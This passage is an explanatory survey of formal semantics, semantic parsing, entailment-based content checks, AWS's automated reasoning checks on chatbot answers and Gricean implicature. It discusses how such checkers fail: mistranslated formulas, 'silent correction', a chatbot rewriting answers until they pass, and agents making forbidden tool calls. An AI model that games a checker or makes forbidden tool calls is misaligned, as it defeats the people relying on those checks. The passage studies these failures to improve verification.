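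Discourse representation theory, which Hans Kamp published in 1981, solves this by building one structure for the whole text. This discourse representation structure, or DRS, is usually drawn as a box. The top lists discourse referents, which stand for things the text has introduced, and below them are the conditions they must meet. After the first sentence, the box contains the referent x and the conditions patient(x) and takes(x, warfarin). The second sentence adds bruises(x) to the same box. The text is true in a model if some individual meets all three conditions.

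"Every" and negation open inner boxes, and later sentences can't refer to what those boxes introduce. This explains why "The patient takes no drug. It is white" sounds wrong. The theory narrows down what a pronoun can refer to, but it can leave more than one candidate. In "The nurse called the patient because she was ill", readers can guess who was ill only from what they know about nurses and patients.

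### Measured coverage

Montague's best-known paper, from 1973, defines a fragment of English with about three dozen words, not counting pronouns, and 17 grammar rules. Linguists have since analysed far more of English, but usually one phenomenon at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writing fragments with a fully explicit grammar has become much less popular since the 1980s.

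In the 1990s, a European project called FraCaS collected 346 problems to test how well such theories handle inference. Each has one to five premises and a question whose answer is "yes", "no" or "don't know". The problems cover quantifiers, comparatives, ellipsis and several other topics. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) warns that the set is too small for general conclusions.

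Researchers still work through such problems one topic at a time. *Implementing a Logical Inference System for Japanese Comparatives* (2025) evaluates a system on the comparatives section of a Japanese counterpart to FraCaS. In a typical problem, the system must decide whether one computer is fast, given that it is faster than another and that the other is fast. The researchers left out tense and aspect and replaced words such as "may" with negation, which left 71 problems. Logic can be very reliable on narrow tasks. *FSLI* (2025) reports 100% accuracy on a set of puzzles about putting things in order, with a grammar and a logic engine written for that task.

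Parsers for open text translate any sentence they receive into a meaning representation. The Parallel Meaning Bank, a collection of texts paired with DRSs, is one of the main resources for training and testing them. Its 2024 release has 9,057 English texts for training and 1,132 for testing, with hand-corrected DRSs. The test texts average about five words in length, for example "Bill did not commit the crime."

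The usual score, Smatch, breaks two meaning representations into small facts, such as "the agent of event 1 is person 2", and computes the F1 of their overlap. *Is neural semantic parsing good at ellipsis resolution, or isn't it?* (Zhang and Bos, 2025) reports 96.6 out of 100 for its best parser, a fine-tuned language model with 9 billion parameters. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Zhang, 2026) reports about 91.7 for a model less than a tenth of that size. The method in the 2026 paper guarantees a well-formed DRS within a length limit, but that DRS can still give the wrong meaning.

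Longer texts are much harder to parse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gaining More Insight into Neural Semantic Parsing with Challenging Benchmarks*, corrected the DRSs of 138 texts averaging 61 words and tested five parsers on them. The last column gives the share of outputs for long texts that did not form a valid graph.

| Parser | F1, short texts | F1, long texts | Invalid on long texts (%) |
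|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.6 | 43.7 | 19.2 |
| mT5 | 88.8 | 38.8 | 34.6 |
| mBART | 89.1 | 22.0 | 53.8 |
| DRS-MLM | 91.5 | 20.0 | 57.7 |
| ByT5 | 91.4 | 5.5 | 65.4 |

The researchers treat the long-text scores as rough, because their scoring program may not find the best match between large graphs. These parsers are also older and smaller than the best ones of 2025. Zhang and Bos tested those on the short texts and on 120 texts with ellipsis, but not on the long set. Newer parsers may well do better on long texts, but 61 words is still less than half a page.

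A score of 96 is also weaker evidence of correct inference than it seems, because leaving out a negation may change only a few of the facts in a graph but reverses the text's meaning. On the 120 texts with ellipsis, such as "Ann likes grapes, and Bea does, too", the parser with the best standard score fell to 78.1 without extra training. Zhang and Bos inspected their best model's errors and found that it had copied the missing phrase correctly in all but three texts. Its more common mistakes included wrong relations between clauses and the wrong order of tense and negation, which can change what follows from a text.

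General-purpose language models do not solve the problem. In *Scoring Both Directions*, Dan (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for the meaning representations of 998 sentences in the notation of the English Resource Grammar, a large hand-written grammar. Opus matched the reference exactly on 1.4% of them, compared with 50.5% for the grammar's own parser. The comparison favours the parser, because the references are analyses from the same grammar and the parser's ranking model was trained on these texts. Opus usually chose the right words but missed the grammar's conventions. For instance, a model might use the predicate for finding an object where the grammar has a separate one for finding something to be the case.

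In the opposite direction, Opus turned the representations into good English sentences. But such an error in translating English into logic can affect a proof even if people might consider it trivial, because a prover treats two predicates with different names as unrelated unless an axiom connects them. Even the hand-written grammar's parser is too unreliable for whole texts. If it got each sentence exactly right with probability 0.505, independently of the others, it would get all of a ten-sentence text right about once in a thousand attempts. Many deviations wouldn't affect the inference of interest, but a proof would have to establish which ones.

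### What inference costs

Even with a perfect parser, a program must still determine what follows from the formulas. Since the early 2000s, the logician Ian Pratt-Hartmann and his co-authors have studied how hard this is for different fragments of English. They usually study satisfiability, which is whether some model makes every sentence in a given set true. Checking satisfiability also answers questions about entailment, because T entails C exactly when no model makes T true and C false.

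| Grammar allowed | Sample sentence | Cost of deciding satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| "Every", "some" and "no" with nouns | Every nurse is a runner. | NLOGSPACE-complete |
| Also transitive verbs | Every nurse knows some doctor. | Polynomial time |
| Relative clauses, including negative ones, but no transitive verbs | Every nurse who is not a smoker is a runner. | NP-complete |
| Relative clauses and transitive verbs | Every nurse who knows some doctor is a runner. | EXPTIME-complete |
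| Also pronouns, each referring to the nearest permitted noun phrase | Every nurse who calls a doctor trusts every patient who thanks him, where "him" means the nurse. | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Also pronouns, referring to any permitted noun phrase | The same sentence, where "him" may also mean the doctor. | Undecidable |

Computers can solve problems in the first two classes fast enough to handle long texts. For NP-complete problems, nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every input. For EXPTIME-complete problems, no such algorithm exists, and the time needed for the hardest inputs grows exponentially. If each additional sentence doubles the work, 100 more sentences multiply it by about 10^30. NEXPTIME-complete problems are at least as hard. These are worst cases, and provers are often much faster on the inputs people give them.

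The complexity results for the first and third fragments appear in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022), and those for the second and fourth in *On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments*. The last two rows come from Pratt-Hartmann's 2004 work on pronouns. He measures nearness along the sentence's grammatical tree, not by word order, so the nearest candidate for "him" is the subject, "every nurse", rather than "a doctor", which is inside a relative clause. Small changes to a fragment can have large effects. For example, *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) allows negated subjects such as "some non-artist" in the fragment with transitive verbs but no relative clauses, which makes satisfiability EXPTIME-complete instead of polynomial.

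Background facts can have the same effect as extra grammar. Many simple English sentences translate into first-order formulas with only two variables, and satisfiability for such formulas is decidable. Pratt-Hartmann (2017) proved that satisfiability in finite models stays decidable if one relation is required to be transitive (*The Finite Satisfiability Problem for Two-Variable, First-Order Logic with one Transitive Relation*). "Is part of" is transitive, because a part of a part is a part of the whole. With two transitive relations, or with one plus an equivalence relation such as "has the same active ingredient as", the problem is undecidable. A specification that mentions parts and ingredients could need both kinds of relation.

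### Containment as entailment

Truth conditions suggest a definition of what it means for a text to contain something:

> Text T contains content C if T together with a background theory K entails C.

The background theory K is a set of facts written as logical axioms. With a suitable K, this definition corrects both errors that a word list made about warfarin. "Aspirin is fine with your blood thinner" contains the claim that aspirin is safe with warfarin if K includes the fact that the patient's blood thinner is warfarin. "Do not take aspirin with warfarin unless your doctor says so" mentions both drugs but doesn't entail that claim. Two texts with the same truth conditions get the same verdict, even in different languages, as long as the parser translates both correctly.

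But the logic fixes the meanings of only a few words. "Every" contributes the same function in all models, whereas "toxic" can denote any set, including the set of all teaspoons. So "This mushroom is toxic" does not by itself entail that eating the mushroom is dangerous. Montague used axioms called meaning postulates to exclude unwanted models, and K can include postulates for "toxic". But someone has to write them and decide at what dose and for whom a substance counts as toxic.

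If K contains too little, the check misses errors that any pharmacist would notice. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Take two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol every two hours." Over a day that is 12 doses of 1,000 mg, or 12 grams, three times the usual adult maximum of 4 grams. The check can detect this only if K contains the maximum, enough arithmetic to multiply the doses, and an axiom that "every two hours" continues through the day.

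This sentence is also a command, which is neither true nor false, so it has no entailments in the sense defined above. Semanticists have extended Montague's method to questions and commands, and a parser could translate this one as "The text recommends taking two tablets every two hours." But "recommends" behaves like "seeks", in that recommending a dose doesn't logically entail recommending its consequences. So K also needs axioms about what a recommendation commits its author to.

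Reported speech causes a similar problem for weapon instructions. If a character in a story says that certain steps produce a poison, the story entails that the character said so, not that the steps work. A reader can still copy the steps. To catch such instructions, a specification must also count claims that a text only reports, but then it would flag useful warnings such as "Some people wrongly believe that aspirin is safe with warfarin".

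Making K stronger isn't always safer. If K alone entails C, every text contains C, even an empty one. For example, if K includes enough chemistry to derive that certain steps produce a nerve agent, then a weather forecast contains that claim. Adding the condition that K alone must not entail C doesn't fix this, because then no text contains the claim, even one that spells out every step. The definition is useful only when K leaves out the forbidden content but includes whatever readers would use to work it out. Choosing such a K means deciding what readers already know, which is the problem of baselines of public knowledge.

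If K includes the fact that aspirin is unsafe with warfarin, a text that calls the combination safe contradicts K. In ordinary logic, a contradiction entails every claim C, because no model makes all the premises true, so C holds trivially in every model that does. By the definition, the text therefore contains every claim, including instructions for a nerve agent. One can repair this by dropping the parts of K that conflict with the text, or by using a logic in which contradictions don't entail everything. But there may be several ways to drop parts of K, and the specification must include a rule for choosing one.

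Even if all of these questions were settled, entailment in first-order logic would still be undecidable, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936. A program that searches systematically for a proof will eventually find one if T and K entail C, but it may run forever if they don't. This is a problem for a filter that passes a text only when the forbidden content is absent, because an hour without finding a proof doesn't show that none exists.

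A sound check can block the text unless it proves that T and K do not entail C, for example by finding a model in which T and K are true and C is false. Its guarantee is relative to the parser and K. How many harmless texts it would block depends on how often it finds such a proof within the time limit. Limiting the length of the texts doesn't produce an algorithm for the remaining cases, for the same reason as in Amer and colleagues' example of false arithmetic.

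Even a perfect version of the check would cover only what follows from the text's literal content, so it would miss implicatures.

### Writing in a smaller English

Several of these problems come from ordinary English rather than from logic. A system could avoid them by writing in a controlled natural language, which is a precisely defined subset of a natural language with rules that give each sentence one meaning. Attempto Controlled English, developed at the University of Zurich, looks like plain English, but a program can translate every correct Attempto text unambiguously into a DRS.

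Attempto resolves ambiguity by convention. The phrase that comes first takes the wider scope, so "Every patient takes a drug" means only that each patient takes some drug, possibly a different one. Someone who means a single drug must write "There is a drug that every patient takes." A pronoun refers to the most recent suitable noun phrase. Writers have to learn these rules, and a reader who doesn't know them may give a sentence a different meaning than the program does.

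Text that follows the rules can be parsed without error. *Attempto Controlled English*, an introduction to the language, describes it as equivalent to full first-order logic, so inference can still fail to terminate. A designer who wants guaranteed answers could restrict the grammar further, to one of the decidable fragments. A drug leaflet written in such a fragment might include "No patient who takes warfarin takes aspirin", which needs only relative clauses and transitive verbs, but it could not explain why or discuss exceptions at any length.

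Attempto leaves the meanings of content words as open as before. It gives "Every toxic drug is dangerous" exactly one logical form, but someone must still specify in K which drugs are toxic.

The larger loss is coverage, because almost nothing that people write, or that chatbots write by default, follows Attempto's rules. A chatbot could be restricted to answering in Attempto, which would give it far more possible answers than a list of approved templates. Alternatively, a language model could translate ordinary text into the restricted language. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) proposes this approach. Its small grammar "trades coverage for exactness" and allows no ambiguity in the constructions it handles, while a language model rewrites other sentences to fit. The guarantee applies only to the rewritten text. To confirm that this text means the same as the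 original, someone has to compare the two, which is the informal judgement that the logic was supposed to replace.

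## Amazon's automated reasoning checks on chatbot answers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which translates chatbot answers into logic and tests them against a formal specification. Companies use it to find out whether the answers agree with a written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. The service translates statements only into the vocabulary of a single policy, which is a much smaller task than parsing open text.

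### From a policy document to a verdict

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the service works. Nearly all of them work at AWS.

The first step is autoformalisation, the automatic translation of natural language into a formal language. A language model goes through the policy document passage by passage and writes typed variables and logical rules. A variable's type determines its possible values, such as yes or no, a number, or an item from a fixed list. Each variable has an English description. The service then merges variables from different passages that seem to mean the same thing. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

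People who know the policy can optionally review the result. They can read the rules in logical notation or simple template English, and write test questions with the verdicts they expect.

When the chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the question and answer into premises (P) and a conclusion (C), using only the policy's variables. The service then checks whether each translation entails "if P, then C", so two formulas that look different can still count as agreeing. By default, all three translations must agree.

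Finally, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver tests the claim. It takes a set of formulas about truth values and numbers and searches for values of the variables that make all of them true. If there are none, it can often prove that. If the solver proves that no values make the policy rules M and the premises P true but C false, then M and P entail C.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | M and P entail C. |
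| Invalid | M and P entail that C is false. |
| Satisfiable | C is consistent with M and P but does not follow from them. |
| Impossible | P contradicts M. |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few of the translations agree. |
| No translations | The policy's variables cannot express the text. |
| Too complex | The text or its translation exceeds the service's limits. |

The service tests for "Impossible" before "Valid", so it does not label a claim "Valid" just because contradictory premises entail every claim. The rules contain no quantifiers such as "every" and "some", because An and colleagues consider complex quantification rare in policy documents. This removes one source of undecidability, but the rules can still include products of variables, and no algorithm can solve all equations with such products over whole numbers. If the solver runs out of time, the service does not confirm the answer.

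According to AWS's user guide, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service only returns findings and doesn't block anything itself. The company using it decides whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for clarification.

### A parental-leave rule

One of An and colleagues' examples is the policy "Employees with 1+ year of service get parental leave". With a number called *months* and a yes-or-no variable called *eligible*, the rule could be:

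> M: *eligible* if and only if *months* ≥ 12

Suppose the chatbot writes, "You qualify for parental leave since you've worked here for 18 months." The translation is:

> P: *months* = 18
> C: *eligible*

The solver looks for values that make M and P true and *eligible* false. It finds none, because 18 is at least 12, so the verdict is Valid. If the answer is that someone qualifies after 3 months, the verdict is Invalid. If the policy also requires a form and the answer omits it, the verdict is Satisfiable. The solver then returns one scenario where the claim is true and one where it is false, and the chatbot can use them to add the missing condition.

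Translating even this rule involves a choice. The English sentence doesn't rule out leave for newer employees. A literal translation would be "if *months* ≥ 12, then *eligible*", and the three-month answer would then be Satisfiable, because no rule excludes it. An and colleagues label that answer Invalid, so they must read the policy as covering only employees with a year of service. Most readers would probably do the same, but the translator or a reviewer has to add that restriction to the formula.

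The models can also make mistakes when they translate an answer. Suppose an employee asks, "I came here as a contractor 18 months ago and became an employee 8 months ago. Can I take parental leave?" The chatbot says yes. If only time as an employee counts, the correct premise is *months* = 8 and the verdict is Invalid. If a model writes *months* = 18 instead, the verdict is Valid. The solver's proof is correct in both cases, and the solver can't detect the mistake because it receives only the formulas. Comparing three translations won't help if all three models make the same mistake, which is likely if the variable's description is "how many months ago the person started here".

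A policy may also lack a relevant variable. The user guide gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which might pass if the policy has no variable for whether the note is fake.

### What the 99 per cent measures

When AWS made the service generally available in August 2025, it advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". The launch post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), doesn't explain how AWS measured this. The closest figure in the paper is a "soundness" of 99.4%. Soundness here is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, rather than an absolute property.

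The evaluation of Amazon's checks used an adapted version of ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, where many answers hold only under certain conditions. The test set contained 377 correct answers and 186 others, most of them made by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition or swapping yes and no. Running every item three times gave 1,689 decisions. Nobody reviewed the automatically written rules before the test.

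| Method | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers confirmed (of 1,131) | Soundness (%) | Share of approvals that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations | 10 | 169 | 99.4 | 5.6 |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4 | 7.8 |
| Language-model judge, three unanimous votes | 30 | 366 | 98.2 | 7.6 |
| Language-model judge with extended reasoning | 49 | 622 | 97.1 | 7.3 |
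| LINC, an earlier translator into logic | 1 | 75 | 99.9 | 1.3 |

The service confirmed only 14.9% of the correct answers and left the other 962 unconfirmed. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. A checker can also achieve high soundness by rarely approving anything. On this dataset, a program that approved 3% of answers at random would average 99% soundness.

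For someone who relies on an approval, the last column is more informative. About one in 18 of the service's approvals was wrong, only slightly better than for the judges that use no logic. With 10 wrong approvals, the difference could be chance. LINC did better on this measure but failed to produce a verdict for 696 of the 1,689 decisions. These shares depend on what share of the checked answers are wrong. If 95% of a chatbot's answers were correct and the service's error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of its approvals would be wrong.

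An and colleagues defend the low confirmation rate. Their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day, where a wrong promise about a refund is worse than sending a correct answer to a human. The chatbot can also revise an answer that isn't confirmed. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers judged Valid from 9% to 46%. But the service itself judged the revised answers, and a chatbot that rewrites an answer until it passes may arrive at wording that the translators mistranslate. The only human check was on 14 questions that the source documents don't answer. After up to ten rounds, the service had approved an answer to one of them, while the unanimous judges had approved answers to nine.

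Human review of the rules seems to help a lot. For Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of review raised the number of correct answers confirmed from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from two to zero, although the test was small and the reviewers had used some of its questions while revising the rules. The policy first denies refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then later lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The automatic translation missed these exceptions, so the solver found that a passenger who had been refused boarding contradicted the rules. It returned the verdict Impossible, which led the reviewers to the two conflicting rules.

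The policy also offers a refund if departure "is delayed by at least 5 hours", but it doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight qualify. The airline hasn't decided this, so no translation of the policy can be faithful on that point.

### A correct proof about the wrong formula

The proof is most valuable when several rules interact. In another of An and colleagues' examples, a senior citizen with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot says this isn't enough. Admission is $37.50, less a 40% discount for seniors, plus a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, which comes to $35.75. Visitors can also buy $1 credits for $0.60 each, but using them caps the discount at 25%. Two Claude models from 2025 approved the chatbot's answer because they assumed the smaller discount made credits pointless. The solver found that buying 15 credits brings the total down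 to about $35.34, so the senior can get in.

But the policy states only that the tax applies to "the final expense". The solver's result assumes this means the amount the visitor actually spends. If it means the admission fee before credits, the cheaper option costs about $35.94 and the chatbot was right. The solver can prove what follows from either reading, but someone has to choose which one to use.

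In *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, several of whom are at AWS, study wrong translations that lead to the same verdict as a correct reference translation. For example, if the leave rule says *months* > 12 instead of *months* ≥ 12, the 18-month answer still gets the verdict Valid. The mistake matters when the company reuses the rule for someone with exactly 12 months of service. The paper proves that no score based on the verdict alone can separate such translations from correct ones. This follows from the definition, since translations with the same verdict get the same score.

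Other methods can do better because they examine both the text and the formulas. Singh and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether a formula matches a problem. Given one correct and one wrong translation, it scored the correct one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 86% for a vote among five translations. A round-trip check, which translates the formula back and compares the result with the original, scored only 58% on a related set, where guessing would get 50%. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose a stricter version of this check for statutes. It translates the formula back into English, formalises that English, and uses a solver to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. The formulas will still agree if the first one misreads the statute and the English paraphrase repeats the misreading.

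Most recent measurements of translation errors come from mathematics and logic exercises, and the rates vary with the task:

- *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) reports a manual review of 50 reasoning steps that had passed a solver. The translations of 46 were faithful, with a margin of error from 81% to 97%.
- *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 1.8% of the mathematics problems that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had formalised. The detector looks for statements that allow more than one answer, so it misses errors that leave the answer unique.
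- *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean, a language for formal proofs. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones.

The *LeanSide* result is the most worrying for a checker, because the translation failed most often on the steps a checker is supposed to catch. In 12 cases, a student's small slip produced an invalid formula, and the software fixed the slip while trying to make the formula compile. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this "silent correction". Amazon's service could correct a slightly wrong condition in a chatbot answer in the same way and then approve the answer, though nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

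Rejecting doubtful translations doesn't always help either. *VeriTrans* (Liu, Srivastva and colleagues, 2026) translated 2,100 English specifications into logic and got the right verdict for 94.5%. When it kept only the two thirds whose translations back into English used similar words to the original, about 94% of the verdicts were correct, so the filter discarded a third of the items for no visible gain in accuracy.

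### Dividing a policy between logic and learned judgement

One way to avoid translating prose is to check actions instead. AI agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests, such as one to cancel a particular order. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tests every call against rules written in Lean before the call takes effect. The tool's arguments already have types, and the system takes facts such as who owns an order from the company's database, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer agreed. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. Sankar and colleagues also proved that the checking program always matches the logical definition of the rules.

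In their customer-service tests, agents made at least 33 tool calls that the rules forbid without this check, and none with it. But the researchers formalised only the parts of the English policy that apply to tool calls. A language model that judged conversations by the whole policy still found violations in 5.6% of them, compared with 9.7% without the check. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, but the proof doesn't cover false information that an agent gives a customer without calling a tool.

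*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) automates more of the review. A program looks for contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a second language model judges whether the rules match the English, so faithfulness again depends on a learned judgement.

Where prose is unavoidable, a system can apply logic to the parts that have exact values. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that helps assessors write reports about damaged medical devices. Before a language model writes anything, logical rules check whether the required information is present. Afterwards, the system checks that dates and identifiers match the source exactly, and scores free text by its estimated similarity in meaning to the source. It detected over 83% of invented dates and identifiers and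 72% of invented details in free text. The exact comparison is deterministic, so the missed dates and identifiers presumably result from errors in locating them in the text.

Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, give up proofs to cover a wider range of policies. Their system turns a written policy into a Python program that asks small language models narrow questions and combines the answers. If a policy requires escalating a conversation after three complaints, a small model might decide whether each message is a complaint while ordinary code counts them. This design, with logic at the top and learned concepts below, is close to Level 4 on the scale by Dalrymple and colleagues. A stronger model generates cases in which the program might depart from the policy and consults the policy to label them, and the system uses these cases to revise the program. Mazza and Levi report higher accuracy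 than other methods in most of their tests and verdicts that rarely change between runs. A reviewer can also see which answer caused a verdict. However, the system relies on the stronger model's interpretation of the policy, with no independent check.

By contrast, *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) puts formal rules for financial reports into a model's prompt as guidance and doesn't run a solver on the model's answers. This may improve the answers, but it doesn't prove anything about them.

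### Why "no harmful advice" does not fit

A rule can completely define who is *eligible* for leave because the employer has the authority to decide this, and a reviewer can compare the rule with the policy document. Nobody has that authority over what counts as "harmful", and there is no equivalent document to check a rule against. *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, warns that the method "isn't suitable for subjective decisions that require human judgment".

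A leave decision also depends on only a few facts, which the employee usually knows. Other written rules need a larger vocabulary of variables. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates English requirements into logic about sequences of events, identifies missing vocabulary as the main obstacle to formalising driving law. Medical advice would presumably need even more variables, to cover every drug, condition and circumstance that might matter.

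The solver also has less to prove for a leave question than for a check on harmful advice. For a leave question, it has to prove one claim, and a remark about the weather can go untranslated. To show that an answer contains no harmful advice, the system has to account for every sentence. A pharmacist could easily write a rule with the daily maximum for paracetamol, and the system would then mark advice to take two 500 mg tablets every two hours as Invalid. But if the answer gives a correct dose and adds "You can skip your other medicines while you have a fever", a policy about paracetamol may have no variable for the second part. A company could reject every answer with an untranslated part, but it would still depend on a language model to recognise that something was missing, and it might reject most useful answers. An employer can send unconfirmed answers to its personnel department, but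 a general chatbot has no doctor to send them to.

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that conclusions which follow logically from true premises can still lead people to false beliefs. This problem would remain even if every sentence were translated perfectly. For example, the answer "You can take parental leave once you've worked here for two years" is Valid under the one-year rule, because anyone with two years of service qualifies. But an employee who has worked there for 14 months would probably conclude, wrongly, that they have to wait.

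## Grice's reference letter, euphemism and coded language

The employee who concludes that leave starts only after two years has made a reasonable inference from a true sentence, because a helpful speaker would have mentioned a shorter time if it were enough. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of such inferences in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), and one of his examples is a reference letter. A teacher writing about a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job says only that the pupil has an excellent command of English and attended tutorials regularly. Both statements may be true, and neither entails anything about his ability in philosophy, but anyone on the hiring committee will conclude that he is no good at it.

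Grice's explanation starts from the cooperative principle, which is that people in a conversation normally contribute what its shared purpose requires at that point. More specific maxims fall under four headings:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

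The teacher openly breaks the first maxim of quantity, since he knows the committee wants to hear about philosophy. He can't be refusing to cooperate, because then he needn't have written at all. He can't lack information either, because the man is his pupil. So he must want to convey something he is reluctant to write down, and this makes sense only if he thinks the pupil is bad at philosophy.

Grice counts this as a conversational implicature because a hearer could work it out by such an argument, even if most hearers grasp it at once. The argument uses the conventional meaning of the words, the maxims, the context, other background knowledge, and the assumption that speaker and hearer share all of this. A program that receives only the text has the words but must get everything else from another source.

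### Cancelling and rewording

One test for an implicature is whether the speaker can cancel it. If the teacher adds "He is also the best philosopher I have ever taught", the bad impression disappears and the letter contains no contradiction. A speaker can't cancel an entailment this way, because denying it produces a contradiction, as in "John walks and sings, but he doesn't walk".

This is awkward for the definition of containment as entailment. In ordinary logic, a text that entails a claim still entails it after any sentence is added. If someone added an axiom to the background theory K so that the original letter entailed "He is bad at philosophy", the longer letter, with its high praise, would entail that too. Non-monotonic logics avoid this by letting new premises remove old conclusions. But the author of the specification would have to write the default rules, such as "a referee who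 omits the main skill thinks the candidate lacks it", along with all their exceptions.

The test has exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the question "Is Tom 65 or blind?" and the answer "Tom is 65." The speaker may well implicate that Tom is 65 or blind, which the answer also entails. Grice later declined to treat the test as decisive. But most implicatures are not entailments, so checking what a text states or entails will usually miss them.

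A second test is whether the implicature survives rewording. "He writes beautifully and never missed a tutorial" implies the same thing as the original letter, because the inference depends on which facts the teacher chose to mention and hardly at all on how he worded them. Grice calls this nondetachability. A list of forbidden words therefore can't detect the implicature, since the letter contains no suspicious word and a new version needn't share any words with the old one.

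Rewording does remove an implicature that depends on the manner of expression. In another of Grice's examples, a reviewer writes that a singer produced sounds corresponding closely to the score of "Home Sweet Home". Readers conclude that the performance was dreadful, but they wouldn't if the reviewer had written that she sang it. The two sentences have nearly the same truth conditions, so a rule that treats all texts with the same truth conditions alike would get one of them wrong.

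Some implicatures seem regular enough to build into a parser. "Some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all of them do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature*, Gennaro Chierchia and colleagues argued in 2011 that this is part of the meaning of such sentences, though other linguists disagree. If Chierchia and colleagues are right, a parser could translate "some" as "some but not all" where appropriate, but it would still have to recognise where that is. In reply to "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?", for example, the same sentence conveys that the speaker doesn't know. This approach wouldn't work for the letter, because its extra meaning isn't attached to any particular word.

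What a speaker has implied can also be unclear. Grice imagines someone remarking that a friend who works in a bank "hasn't been to prison yet". This might mean that the friend is easily tempted, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice accepts that the list of possible explanations may be open-ended, in which case what the speaker implied is also indeterminate. Anyone writing a specification that forbids implying a certain claim has to decide whether such a remark violates it.

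### "Some" and "all" in numbers

The Rational Speech Act framework, the main mathematical model of this kind of inference, treats speaker and listener as reasoning about each other. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) illustrates it with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker refers to one of them with a single word, "blue". The listener should lean towards the blue square, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". The model gives the blue square a probability of 0.6.

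*A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) sets out the equations. Let *m* be a possible state of the world, *u* an utterance and P(*m*) the listener's prior belief in *m*. Let *l*(*m*, *u*) be 1 if *u* is literally true in *m* and 0 otherwise. If all utterances are equally easy to produce, then:

- Literal listener: L₀(*m* | *u*) ∝ *l*(*m*, *u*) P(*m*)
- Speaker: S₁(*u* | *m*) ∝ L₀(*m* | *u*)^α
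- Pragmatic listener: L₁(*m* | *u*) ∝ S₁(*u* | *m*) P(*m*)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the results by their sum gives probabilities. The number α, the speaker's rationality, measures how strongly the speaker prefers the most informative utterance.

Suppose a doctor reports on a trial in which either all the patients recovered or some but not all did. The two states are equally likely, and α is 1. The doctor can say "Some recovered" or "All recovered".

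1. "Some" is literally true in both states, so a literal listener who hears it gives each a probability of 1/2. A literal listener who hears "all" is certain that all recovered.
2. If only some recovered, the doctor has to say "some", because "all" would be false. If all recovered, "some" has weight 1/2 and "all" has weight 1, so the doctor says "some" with probability 1/3 and "all" with probability 2/3.
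3. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" compares 1 with 1/3. Dividing by their sum gives 3/4 for "some but not all" and 1/4 for "all".

The listener now thinks "not all" is more likely, although the doctor's words are true either way. A formal specification could therefore cover implied content by forbidding every text that would lead the pragmatic listener to assign a forbidden claim a probability above, say, 1/2. This rule is exact, and it covers claims that the text doesn't entail. It also avoids the question of whether a chatbot has the beliefs and intentions that Grice's definition requires of a speaker, because it uses only the listener's probabilities.

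But few of the inputs come from the text. For example, someone has to decide what else the doctor could have said. If "Some but not all recovered" is a third option and just as easy to say, a doctor who knows that only some recovered will choose plain "some" with probability 1/3. That is the same probability as when all recovered, so the listener again gives each possibility probability 1/2 and the implicature disappears. Modellers can restore it by adding a penalty for longer phrases, but then they have to choose the size of the penalty. *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (2023) treats listeners as uncertain about which alternatives count and averages over possible sets of alternatives, which requires a probability for each set.

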